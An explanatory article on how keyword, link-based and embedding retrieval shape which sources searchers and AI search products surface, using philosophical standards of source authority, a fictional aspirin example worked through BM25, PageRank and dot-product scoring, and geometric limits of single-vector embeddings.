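# How semantic search and embedding retrieval change which sources people encounter

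## How sources are chosen and what a good mix would look like

Semantic search retrieves documents by meaning rather than by exact words. In most current systems, a machine-learning model turns each query and document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts the model treats as similar have embeddings that are close together, and the system returns the documents closest to the query. Older search engines relied mainly on matching words and counting links. Many search engines now combine all of these methods, and AI search products, such as chatbots with web access and Google's AI Overviews, write an answer from the few pages this combination returns. Each method ranks pages differently, so a change of method can change how often people read small institutions, dissenting views or older pages.

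### From a question to a source

Google describes its search engine as working in three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. No central register of web pages exists, so programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and read lists of addresses that site owners submit. They skip pages whose owners forbid crawling and pages behind a login. Google stores what it learns about the pages it keeps in a database called the index, but it doesn't guarantee any page a place there. During indexing, it also groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative one as the page that may appear in results. Crawling and indexing happen before anyone types a question, so a better ranking method cannot recover a source excluded at either stage.

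When a question arrives, a fast method picks candidates from the index, because comparing the question closely with every page would take too long. A slower model, called a reranker, can then improve their order, but it cannot promote a page that the first search missed. In *Design Challenges for a Multi-Perspective Search Engine*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) likewise find candidate documents with a scalable search that takes little compute, then apply language models that need more only to those candidates.

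Keyword retrieval ranks pages by the query words they contain. *The Politics of Search* (Granka, 2010), a review by a researcher who worked at Google, gives the example of a search for "Iraq", where the engine treats a page that mentions the word once as less helpful than one that mentions it many times. Words that are rare across the web count for more, and the engine corrects for page length because long pages contain more of every word. A page about a "vocalist" does not match a search for "singer" unless the engine has a separate way of handling synonyms.

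Link-based ranking scores a page by how many other pages link to it and how well linked those pages are. The standard method is PageRank, which Google has used since its launch. Clicks can also affect ranking. Granka explains that if searchers choose the third result more often than the two above it, an engine may move it up.

Embedding retrieval uses a model called a dense retriever, which computes embeddings for pages in advance, then computes one for the query and returns the pages whose embeddings are nearest to it. A page that says "vocalist" can match a search for "singer" even if the page and the query share no words. The retriever scores pages by how similar their text is to the query, without counting links or checking who wrote them.

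Real products combine these methods. Google's guide to its ranking systems still lists PageRank as part of the core, alongside a system that matches concepts in queries to concepts in pages, systems that favour fresh content for some queries, and systems meant to raise reliable pages. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* adds that the weight of each factor depends on the query, so freshness counts for more in a search for news than in a search for a definition. A blend of keyword and embedding scores, often with links and clicks added, is usually called hybrid retrieval. An experiment on a dense retriever alone therefore tests only one component, while an audit of a chatbot tests a whole product, and embeddings may explain a lot or very little of what the auditors find.

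A conventional search engine shows a list of links, the organic results, sometimes with advertisements around them. AI search passes a few of the pages to a language model, which writes an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This changes what the product vouches for. Simon Knight's *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2012), a commentary on the philosopher Thomas Simpson's article of the same name, argued that a search engine is a second-order informant, which can vouch only that somebody is a good source on a question. *"Google Told Me So!" On the Bent Testimony of Search Engine Algorithms* (Narayanan and De Cremer, 2022) treats even a ranking as a kind of testimony. A written answer is clearly testimony, because it makes claims about the subject itself and leaves the sources as links beside the text.

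### Kinds of source

An authoritative source has recognised competence or responsibility on the question. A popular source has many readers, links or clicks. The two properties often go together, which is largely why link-based ranking is useful. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes experts from reputational experts. An expert has a substantial stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to answer new questions in it. A reputational expert is someone whom people widely believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. A health site with millions of visitors and a long record of errors has the reputation without the expertise. Simpson (2011), in *Google, Crowds and Mobs*, worried that an engine that ranks by the behaviour of past users may lead searchers to follow "foolish mobs" instead of a wise crowd, and expected the damage to be worst in specialised subjects.

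The opposite case is an official page that hardly anyone links to, such as a small water board's notice that a chemical has leaked into one town's supply. No source has a better claim to authority on the leak. Goldman (1999), in *Social Epistemology*, uses a similar hazard to show that people depend on experts because it is much more efficient for one competent person to find the poison and announce it than for every resident to test the ground.

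Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik hold that nobody has expert authority unless the public regards them as an expert. Watson (2025) disagrees in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, arguing that the public is not equipped to judge between experts who disagree. The definition used here is closer to Watson's view. The recognition that makes a source authoritative comes from its field or its legal duties, so even a page with very few visitors can have it.

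A minority viewpoint is a position that few people, or few experts, hold, whatever its merit. A fringe source stands outside the recognised institutions of its field and has a poor record of accuracy or none. Because the first term describes a position and the second a source, an expert can hold a minority viewpoint without being a fringe source. An epidemiologist with a long publication record who rejects the prevailing view on some treatment is still an authoritative source. Goldman includes such people in a weak sense of "expert", which covers anyone who knows the evidence and the state of debate thoroughly, even if they turn out to be largely wrong on the main questions. If a crank with no training publishes the same conclusion in much the same words, the two pages could have very similar embeddings, and only information from outside the text would tell them apart.

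A dated page is one whose content reflects an earlier state of affairs, whether or not it is still correct. For example, a council's 2009 page on the maximum height of garden fences is dated if the council has revised its planning rules twice since then, but it is still correct if neither revision changed the limit. A search engine that simply preferred newer pages might replace it with a recent forum post that gets the figure wrong.

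### Ten copies of one press release

Suppose a company announces that its food supplement improves memory, and ten news sites under ten different owners publish the press release with light rewording. A search on the supplement returns all ten. Source diversity is usually measured by counting the different sites, owners or kinds of site in a set of results, and these results score very well on that measure. Their viewpoint coverage, meaning the share of the main positions on the question that appear, is poor because nobody in the set doubts the claim. The ten sites also count as only one independent source, since they all repeat the same press release.

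Granka drew part of this distinction in 2010, separating diversity of ownership from diversity of content and proposing that researchers measure both for each query instead of across the whole web. In a search for diabetes treatments, the lower results often repeated what the higher ones had already covered, and an extra source helps the searcher only if it adds information. Chen and colleagues show similar repetition for the query "Should we all wear masks?" from April and May 2020. The *Washington Post*, the Cleveland Clinic and the University of California, San Francisco are quite different institutions, but their articles in the results largely repeated one another. Conversely, a single encyclopedia article may cover every serious position on a question.

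Independence is harder to see on a results page, and Goldman gives it a precise form. Let H be the claim about the supplement, X the event that the first site asserts it, and Y the event that the second site does. Seeing both assertions multiplies a reader's odds on H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

The first fraction is the weight of the first site alone, and the second is what the second site adds. If the second site is as likely to copy the first when the claim is false as when it is true, its two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the copy adds nothing. A site that repeats 40% of all releases, true and false alike, therefore adds no more evidence than one that repeats them all. Goldman's examples are a guru with slavish followers and a rumour that reaches someone from four people who all heard it in the same place.

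Suppose, for illustration, that the first site would publish the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Its report multiplies the odds by 4, taking an undecided reader from 50% to 80%. Nine copies made whether or not the claim is true leave the reader at 80%. A second, equally reliable site that investigated independently would multiply the odds by 4 again, bringing the reader to about 94%.

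Philosophers disagree about how far the principle reaches. For Barnett, it depends on prediction. If one could have been certain in advance that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one thinker's belief. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies to Goldman that the principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The press-release case leaves some room for doubt. An editor who throws out releases that look wrong is more likely to print a true one than a false one, so the second fraction rises above 1 even though the editor did no reporting. How far it rises depends on how well the editor spots bad releases, which a reader of search results seldom knows.

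Search engines have some defences against repetition. Google hides near-duplicate pages, tries to rank original reporting above pages that merely cite it, and usually limits any one site to two listings among the top results. The two-listing limit helps source diversity, but it doesn't stop ten sites with different owners from repeating the same press release. Hiding near-duplicates removes close copies, but may well miss the release if each newsroom has reworded it.

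### Standards for judging a set of results

The main candidate measures of good search results come from social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge through one another.

The standard of accuracy comes from Goldman, who judges a social practice by whether it leaves its users, on average, believing more truths. Belief comes in degrees, so a practice that raises a person's confidence in a claim from 0.40 to 0.80 has done well if the claim is true and badly if it is false. Agreement has no value of its own on this view, since a community that agreed the earth was flat would have achieved nothing intellectually. But nobody can apply accuracy directly as a rule for ranking. On a disputed question, that would require already knowing which side was right, and then there would be no need to weigh sources.

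Authority is the usual substitute. Simpson's article, as summarised by Knight for the Institute of Network Cultures, includes it among several tests. Precision and recall, the standard engineering measures, are the share of results that are relevant and the share of relevant pages that appear. Timeliness is how soon a searcher reaches a relevant link, and authority prioritisation is how soon they reach a credible one. Google's guidelines for the people who assess its results, which run to more than 170 pages, similarly define high-quality information by expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness.

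Simpson added objectivity, which requires that the order of results reflect "a defensible judgement about the relative relevance of available online reports". For example, a search for important philosophers might put Germans in the top third, the French in the bottom third and everyone else in between. Every page may be relevant and credible, but the order still misleads. Simpson's main target was personalisation, which can feed people more of what they already believe. Knight was unconvinced by either argument. Knight considered personalisation harmless in a search for restaurants, where people want nearby results even if they don't say so. Knight also thought that an engine that did well on recall, authority and timeliness would already be objective, and that if the web itself leans one way, the people who write and link are responsible. That reply works better for a long list than for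 a short one. When there are thousands of credible pages and only ten places, recall will be tiny and many pages will tie on authority, so which positions appear has to depend on something else.

Equal exposure would give each side the same space. Goldman discusses a related idea, Jürgen Habermas's "ideal speech situation", in which every participant has an equal chance to speak. Goldman denies that all communication should work this way, since it seems unobjectionable for newspapers to give columnists more room than other citizens and for philosophy journals to print only work that meets professional standards. But Goldman allows that equality may serve democracy, and that democracy may matter more than knowledge. The remaining standard is exposure in proportion to expert opinion, so a position held by a tenth of the experts gets about a tenth of the places.

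### Ten places and nine experts in ten

A results page might have room for ten sources on a factual question where 90% of the relevant experts hold one view and 10% reject it.

| Standard | Split between majority and dissent | What the engine would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whichever split leaves readers closest to the truth | Which side is right, and how readers respond |
| Authority | None fixed; often 9–1 or 10–0 | Who is competent on this question |
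| Equal exposure | 5–5 | What the sides are |
| Proportion to expert opinion | 9–1 | Who counts as an expert, and how they divide |

A page of search results can consist entirely of authoritative sources and still misrepresent how experts divide on a question. Suppose one in ten experts dissents from the majority view. If the engine fills its ten places with competent sources without regard to their conclusions, the result resembles a random draw from the experts. The chance that no dissenter appears is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, and the chance that two or more appear is about 26%.

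The 5–5 page raises the problem of false balance, which means presenting two positions as if they had similar standing when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. Here the dissenters get five times their share. Even if every page in the list accurately reports its authors' views, readers will conclude that the experts are evenly split if they take the list as a sample of informed opinion rather than as the case for each side. The prototype by Chen and colleagues makes clear that it is presenting both sides by grouping news articles under headings for and against, and it searches only a hand-picked list of trusted sites. It was designed for debates in which no single correct answer is likely to emerge, where equal space is much easier to defend than on a question of fact.

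Whether the 9–1 page is best for accuracy depends on how mistakes are scored. Suppose readers start undecided and end up with confidence in each side equal to its share of the results they see, and suppose the majority has a 90% chance of being right. Goldman's simple measure counts a rise in confidence as a gain if the claim is true and an equal loss if it is false. On this measure, the expected gain is 0 for the 5–5 page, 0.32 for the 9–1 page and 0.40 for the 10–0 page, so leaving the dissenters out is best. If the penalty instead grows with the square of the reader's distance from the truth, which punishes confident errors heavily, the expected penalties are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.10, and the 9–1 page is narrowly best. The case for including a minority that is probably wrong therefore rests partly on how bad it is to be certain and mistaken.

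The assumption that a view held by nine in ten experts has a 90% chance of being right is also doubtful. Goldman argues that a group's weight depends on its members' reliability and independence as well as its size, so a smaller group can outweigh a larger one. If creationists came to outnumber evolutionary biologists, Goldman would not advise a novice to switch sides. Funding can also skew how many sources support each view. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A search engine that matched its results to the published literature in such a field would reproduce the sponsors' influence, even though the results would look proportionate.

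These doubts support giving dissent some space, though not half. Goldman lists the kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments and rebuttals, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and past record. If all ten results on a page support the majority, readers can't see whether it can answer its critics. A page split 5–5 shows the arguments but hides how many experts are on each side. One good dissenting page among ten preserves more of both kinds of evidence, provided it is placed where people will see it. By Granka's account, searchers look at three or four results on average, so few would notice a dissenter in tenth place.

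A chatbot answer that draws on three pages cannot reproduce a 9–1 split among experts. Either all three pages take the majority view, which omits the dissent, or one of them dissents, which more than triples the dissent's share. Three pages drawn at random from the experts would contain no dissenter about 73% of the time. Unlike a list, a written answer can state that about nine experts in ten hold a view and then give the minority's best argument in a sentence. To do that, the system has to retrieve at least one page that reports how the experts divide, and a search for the pages most similar to the question may not return one.

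## What keyword, link and embedding scores each reward

Keyword retrieval, link-based ranking and embedding retrieval each use a different formula to score pages. Scoring the same five pages with all three formulas shows which properties of a source can change its rank.

### Five pages about aspirin

Someone searches for "aspirin heart attack" to find out whether a healthy adult should take a small daily dose to prevent a first heart attack. In this example, doctors used to recommend it to many older people, but health agencies now advise most healthy people not to start. The five pages and all the numbers are fictional.

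- The official page gives a national health agency's current advice. It mostly uses the medical terms "acetylsalicylic acid" and "myocardial infarction".
- The dated page comes from a large hospital, which wrote it in plain language when doctors still recommended the daily dose.
- The expert dissent is a long essay by a cardiologist who thinks the new advice is too cautious.
- The fringe blog belongs to a supplement seller with no medical training, who claims that aspirin causes heart attacks.
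- The forum post reads: "My doctor took me off the little blood-thinning pill I had every morning to ward off a coronary." It contains none of the three query words.

| Page | Length in words | "aspirin" | "heart" | "attack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official page | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dated page | 1,000 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert dissent | 2,000 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Fringe blog | 500 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Forum post | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

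### Keyword scores

The standard keyword formula, BM25, adds up one contribution for each word in the query:

score = sum over query words of w × f / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/A))

Here f is the number of times the word appears on the page, L is the page's length, and A is the average length of pages in the index. The constants k and b control how much repetition and length matter. Engineers usually get good results with k between 1.2 and 2 and b between 0.5 and 0.8, and this example uses 1.5 and 0.75. The weight w depends on how rare the word is:

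w = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of pages in the index and n is the number that contain the word. If the index holds a million pages, of which 1,000 contain "aspirin", 20,000 contain "attack" and 50,000 contain "heart", the weights are 6.91, 3.89 and 2.94. A match on "aspirin" is therefore worth more than twice as much as a match on "heart", because it narrows the search much further.

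Repeating a word raises a page's keyword score, but by less each time. On a page of average length, one use gives 40% of the word's maximum contribution to the score, two give 57%, ten give 87% and a hundred give 98.5%.

The correction for page length is only partial, because a long page may be wordy or may cover more ground. The fringe blog is half the average length, which raises its score. Its eight uses of "aspirin" contribute 6.91 × 8 / (8 + 0.94), or about 6.2, to its total of 12.1. If the seller padded the blog to 2,000 words without using the query words again, the total would fall to about 10.0.

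The dated page scores 10.5, the expert dissent 8.1, the official page 7.2 and the forum post 0. The official page scores low because it uses medical terms. It mentions the drug ten times, eight of them as "acetylsalicylic acid", and it writes "myocardial infarction" six times. If the agency replaced both terms with everyday ones, the page would score 11.7 and move from fourth place to second without changing its advice.

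Matching text alone was never enough for searching the open web. In *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine*, a 2012 reprint of the 1998 paper that presented the Google prototype, Brin and Page reported that a major search engine had answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing only "Bill Clinton Sucks" and a picture. They blamed a standard method of comparing word counts, which often favoured very short pages made up of the query and a few other words.

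### Link scores

PageRank, Brin and Page's answer to this problem, uses information from outside the page. The score of page A is

PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

where T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, and N is the total number of pages. Brin and Page usually set d, the damping factor, to 0.85. Their paper prints the first term as 1 − d, which would make the scores add up to the number of pages. Dividing by N makes them add up to 1, as the paper says they should.

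The definition is recursive because a page's score depends on the scores of the pages that link to it. A computer can give every page the same starting score, then keep reapplying the formula to all of them until the scores stop changing. Brin and Page could do this for 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

They also explained the formula by imagining a "random surfer" who starts on a random page and keeps clicking links without ever going back. At each page, the surfer has a 15% chance of getting bored and jumping to another random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there.

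Suppose the five aspirin pages link to one another as follows.

| Page | Links to | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| Official page | Dated page | 0.420 |
| Dated page | Official page | 0.459 |
| Expert dissent | Dated page | 0.048 |
| Fringe blog | Dated page, expert dissent | 0.043 |
| Forum post | Dated page, fringe blog | 0.030 |

The dated page comes first because all four other pages link to it. The supplement seller links to it only to attack it, but PageRank counts a hostile link the same as a recommendation.

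The official page and the expert's dissenting essay each have one incoming link, but the official page scores almost nine times as high. Its link comes from the dated page, which has a high score and links to nothing else. The essay's link comes from the blog, which has a low score and splits it between two pages. So a page needs links from well-linked pages to score well, and an expert cited only by a fringe blogger gains very little.

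This example exaggerates the gap between the top two pages and the rest, because the official page and the dated page link only to each other. The surfer goes back and forth between them until they get bored. On the real web, most pages would have more outgoing links, which would spread the score more widely.

The forum post has no incoming links, so it gets the minimum score, (1 − d)/N, which is 0.03 with five pages. A new page starts at the same minimum, however good it is. Older pages have had longer to collect links, which suggests that established sites will stay ahead. Only studies of real search traffic can show how much links have concentrated attention.

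PageRank doesn't depend on the query, so a search engine has to combine it with some measure of relevance. Links can help measure relevance too. Brin and Page credited the words of a link, called anchor text, to the page it points to. If the hospital's link to the agency read "latest advice on aspirin and heart attacks", a search for those words could find the official page even if the page never used them. Their prototype had collected more than 259 million pieces of anchor text from a crawl of 24 million pages. Anchor text doesn't help the forum post, since nobody links to it.

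### Embedding scores

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) described an influential dense retriever with two encoders, one for questions and one for passages. Both started as copies of BERT, a language model that had already learned general patterns of English. The team split English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each, and the passage encoder turned each passage into a list of 768 numbers. The question encoder did the same for each question, and the system returned the passages whose numbers were closest to the question's.

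Closeness here means the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying each number in one embedding by the number in the same position in the other and adding up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two embeddings, so only their directions matter. Karpukhin and colleagues found that the dot product worked better than cosine in their system, but both are common.

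Such simple measures allow the system to compute passage embeddings in advance. A reranker reads the question and the passage together, so it can compare them more closely, but it has to start again for every query.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which usually have no clear meaning individually, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the query's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1.

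| Page | Embedding | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official page | (0.9, 0.5) | 1.02 | 0.991 |
| Dated page | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| Expert dissent | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.88 | 0.933 |
| Fringe blog | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.82 | 0.953 |
| Forum post | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.98 | 0.990 |

For the forum post, the dot product is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.98. Dividing by the length of its embedding, about 0.99, gives a cosine similarity of 0.990. The order by cosine similarity is dated page, official page, forum post, fringe blog, expert dissent. The dot product also rewards longer embeddings, regardless of the quality of the page, so it puts the official page first, drops the dated page to third and places the dissent above the blog.

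The forum post now has a good chance of being found. A trained encoder can place "blood-thinning pill" near "aspirin" and "coronary" near "heart attack" because it has learned that the terms in each pair appear in similar contexts. For the same reason, the official page's medical vocabulary no longer makes it harder to find.

### Learning what counts as similar

The encoders learn through contrastive training. Each training example contains a question, one passage labelled relevant (the positive) and several that count as irrelevant (the negatives). The model adjusts its encoders to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

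loss = −ln( e^s(q, p+) / (e^s(q, p+) + sum over negatives of e^s(q, p−)) )

s(q, p) is the similarity of question q and passage p, p+ is the positive passage, and each p− is a negative passage. When the positive passage scores far above every negative one, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0.

In the aspirin example, a trainer might label the official page as the positive and use the fringe blog and the forum post as negatives. Their dot products are 1.02, 0.82 and 0.98, so the fraction is 0.36, barely above the one-in-three chance of picking the official page at random, and the loss is 1.02. If training raised the official page's score to 3 and lowered the others to 0, the fraction would be 0.91 and the loss about 0.09. The same formula would pull the blog towards the query if the trainer labelled the blog as the positive, so any preference for accurate sources has to come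 from whoever chooses the labels.

The choice of negatives also affects what the model learns. According to the survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a model learns little from negatives that are barely related to the query and learns finer distinctions from harder ones. Karpukhin and colleagues tested this on questions people had typed into Google. With seven random negatives per question, the right answer appeared in the top five passages 47.0% of the time. Using the other 127 positives in the same training batch as negatives raised that to 55.8%. Adding one hard negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer, raised it to 65.8%.

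This definition of a hard negative is reasonable when a question has one answer, as "Where was the 8th Dalai Lama born?" does, but less so when the answer is disputed. If the recorded answer to the aspirin question were the agency's advice, the cardiologist's essay could match most of the query and still count as irrelevant, so training would push its embedding away from the query's.

For three of their five question sets, Karpukhin and colleagues also used BM25 to select the positive passage for each question, taking the highest-ranked passage that contained the known answer. A dense retriever trained on those pairs learns partly from a keyword system's rankings. All the passages came from Wikipedia, so the training gave the model little basis for learning to distinguish a health agency from a supplement seller.

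In *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) trained a retriever called Contriever without human labels. They treated two random pieces of the same document as a match and pieces of other documents as non-matches. Half of the training batches came from Wikipedia and half from a large collection of web pages. They used a single encoder for both queries and documents because they found it generally more robust on unfamiliar material. On BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests from different fields, Contriever beat BM25 on 11 of 15 datasets, measured by the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top 100 results.

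Under this method, two passages from the fringe blog make as good a positive pair as two passages from the official page. The model learns which passages are likely to belong together, and false documents are often as consistent in subject and vocabulary as true ones.

### What the three scores predict

The aspirin pages end up in a different order under each formula.

| Page | Keyword rank | Link rank | Embedding rank (cosine) |
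|---|---|---|---|
| Official page | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Dated page | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert dissent | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Fringe blog | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Forum post | Not found | 5 | 3 |

The ranks in this example come from the word counts, links and embeddings chosen for it, so they are not evidence about real search engines. The formulas, however, show what information each score depends on. If the supplement seller copied the official page word for word onto the blog, the copy would have the same keyword score and embedding as the original but a different PageRank. If the agency reversed its advice by deleting the word "not" from one sentence, the page's PageRank would stay the same and its keyword score would barely change. Its embedding might change, but the similarity formula doesn't ensure that the true version is closer to the query than the false one.

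Keyword retrieval should favour pages that use the searcher's own words. That can help a fringe site written in everyday language, but also an expert source if the searcher knows the technical terms. Results should also depend on how people phrase a question, especially where opposing sides use different names for the same thing. Tests by Karpukhin and colleagues support the basic point. Their dense retriever found an answer in the top 20 passages for 78.4% of real Google questions, against 59.1% for the keyword method BM25. But BM25 did better, by 68.8% to 63.2%, on SQuAD, where people wrote the questions while looking at the relevant passage. The researchers thought one reason was that the questions reused so many of the passages' words.

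Modern engines reduce this dependence on exact wording. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes that became an exhibit in the antitrust case against Google, Nayak describes how Google expands "umass" to "University of Massachusetts" before it searches. Weak results for exact keyword matching therefore don't necessarily apply to a commercial search engine that starts from keywords.

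Link-based ranking will probably favour pages that established sites already link to. This may help official pages, but it may also help old pages whose advice is out of date. New sites, isolated experts and small local institutions will probably rank badly even if their information is excellent. But links record a decision by someone other than the page's author, which BM25 and embedding similarity do not.

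Embedding retrieval should find relevant pages that have no links and share no words with the query. Contriever could even find English documents from Arabic queries, despite the different alphabets. This should widen the pool of sources a system can find, but people may not see a wider range, since what they see still depends on how the results are ranked. A page's age, author and reputation affect its similarity score only if they leave traces in the text. An official page, an expert dissent and a fringe blog on the same topic may therefore get very similar scores, and small differences in wording could determine which ranks highest. Training can also lead a model to give higher scores to certain styles of writing, and a single embedding cannot capture everything about a page.

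Moving from keywords to embeddings removes a disadvantage for pages with unusual vocabulary, whether health agencies or cranks wrote them, so it doesn't clearly help or harm any one kind of source. Moving from links to embeddings removes a disadvantage for pages that few others link to, but it also discards the evidence that other sites endorse a page.

When the scores are combined, the result depends on the weights. Karpukhin and colleagues tested a hybrid that took the top 2,000 passages from each method and ranked them all by the BM25 score plus 1.1 times the dot product. It did better than either method alone on SQuAD, at 71.5%, but slightly worse than the dense retriever alone on the Google questions, at 76.6%. If a system used the same weight with the cosine scores in the aspirin example, the forum post would score 1.1 and the official page 8.3, so the post would enter the list of candidates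 but stay at the bottom. A company could describe that system as hybrid search even though the keyword scores determine almost all of the ranking.

### How authority enters

A page can be highly relevant to a question and still be an unreliable source on it. The notes of the call with Nayak mention reports that Google had ranked a Holocaust denier's page first for the query "did the Holocaust occur". Better matching could make this problem worse, because such a page is about exactly that question. Google then changed its system so that reliable pages came first.

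Training labels are one way to bring authority into embedding scores. Google's dense retriever, RankEmbed, is a dual encoder that uses a dot product, according to the notes. In its ruling on remedies in the antitrust case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that Google trained RankEmbed and its successor, RankEmbedBERT, on search logs and scores from human raters. If those scores reflect the expertise and trustworthiness that Google asks raters to value in its guidelines, the model may learn to place text that resembles a reputable health page closer to health queries. But it would learn this from features of the text, such as careful wording or references to trials, which a fringe site can imitate.

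Developers can also add information to the text before encoding it. Karpukhin and colleagues put the Wikipedia article's title in front of each passage. A web search system could similarly add the publisher's name, and a model trained with suitable labels might learn which publishers raters trust. The model would have less evidence about publishers that rarely or never appeared in training, which would again favour established ones.

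The evidence conflicts on how well RankEmbed handles rare queries, which matter most for specialised and local sources. According to notes of the call with Nayak, it can perform poorly on them. The court, citing Nayak's testimony at the earlier trial, found that it particularly helped with them. That testimony was about RankEmbedBERT, a later version that may have fixed a weakness of the first. Both accounts could also be true if the model handles rare queries better than older methods do, but still worse than it handles common ones.

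The most direct method is to score relevance and authority separately. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a second set of notes from the case, describes a quality score that represents trustworthiness. Kim, who started Google's page quality team, says the score is still hugely important. It depends mostly on the site rather than the query, so a careless article on a respected site may rank above a careful one on an unknown site. Kim's team began when "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article to produce thousands of pages on each topic.

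Google also uses clicks, although they are a poor measure of authority. Google's internal slides list relevance, page quality, popularity and authority as separate aspects of search quality, and describe the connection between users' behaviour and the quality of results as "tenuous". Nayak said clicks are easy to manipulate. The top result also gets clicks partly because it is at the top.

A simple way to include authority in a keyword score is to add the natural logarithm of PageRank, multiplied by a chosen weight. With a weight of 1, the aspirin pages score 9.7 for the dated page, 8.9 for the fringe blog, 6.3 for the official page and 5.1 for the expert dissent. With a weight of 3, the official page (4.6) passes the blog (2.6), but the dated page stays first (8.2) and the dissent falls to −1.0. Giving links more weight lowers both the fringe blog and the expert dissent relative to the other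 pages, because neither has many links.

Kim's notes describe PageRank today as a measure of distance from a known good source, and as one input to the quality score. This resembles a variation Brin and Page had proposed, in which the bored surfer always returns to a chosen page or group of pages instead of a random one. They thought this could make the ranking nearly impossible to manipulate. If the bored surfer in the aspirin example always returns to the official page, that page scores 0.54 and the dated page 0.46. The blog, the forum post and the cardiologist's essay all score 0, because no chain of links leads to them from the official page.

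## What a single vector per page cannot represent

A dense retriever usually stores a single embedding for each page or passage. An embedding's dimension is the number of entries in it, from a few hundred to about 4,096 in most current models. A fixed dimension limits which rankings are possible, however well the model is trained.

### A page that can never rank first

Suppose we add a pharmacist's page with the embedding (0.7, 0.6) to the five aspirin pages. Its embedding is halfway between those of the official page (0.9, 0.5) and the fringe blog (0.5, 0.7), so its dot product with any query is the average of theirs. For the earlier query, (0.8, 0.6), the official page scores 1.02, the blog 0.82 and the pharmacist's page 0.92. An average cannot exceed the larger of two numbers, so the pharmacist's page can never score higher than both of the others.

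*Recommendations and User Agency* (2019), a study of recommender systems, shows that when a system ranks by dot product, only items at the corners of the convex hull can come first. The hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The five original aspirin pages are all at corners, while the pharmacist's page is inside.

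Some pages may be unable to rank first for any query, but this seems to be rare when vectors have hundreds of dimensions. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) tested 150 language and translation models, which score each possible next word with a similar calculation. Only 13 had words that could never come first, and those words were mostly rare or garbled fragments of text. For recommender systems, *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) proves that one extra dimension can let every item rank first without making the predictions less accurate.

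Scaling all embeddings to the same length removes the problem. The points then lie on a circle, or on a sphere in higher dimensions, where every point is a corner. If a query points in the same direction as the pharmacist's page, that page has a cosine similarity of 1, and the next closest page, the forum post, has 0.997. Any page whose direction no other page shares therefore ranks first for at least one query.

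### Sets of pages that no query returns

Even if every page can rank first, some pairs of pages may never take the top two places together. For example, four pages could have the vectors north (0, 1), east (1, 0), south (0, −1) and west (−1, 0). A query pointing north-east returns the north and east pages as the top two. But any query that raises the north page's score lowers the south page's score by the same amount, so those two can never both score higher than east and west.

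A relevance matrix records which pages a system should return for each query. It has a row for each query and a column for each page, with a 1 where the page is relevant and a 0 where it isn't. With four pages and two relevant pages per query, there are six possible rows.

| Query | North | East | South | West | Can both relevant pages come top? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
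| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

*The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) gives a similar example with embeddings of different lengths. A third dimension solves the problem for four pages, because if they sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, any two of them can be the top two results for some query. That doesn't settle how many dimensions a larger collection needs.

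Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower bound. Suppose a system has n pages and must be able to return every possible set of k pages. Suppose also that all embeddings have length 1, as in nearly all leading models, and that every relevant page must score at least 2γ above every irrelevant one. The number of dimensions, d, must then satisfy

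d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pages from n. With fewer dimensions, at least one set is out of reach at that margin.

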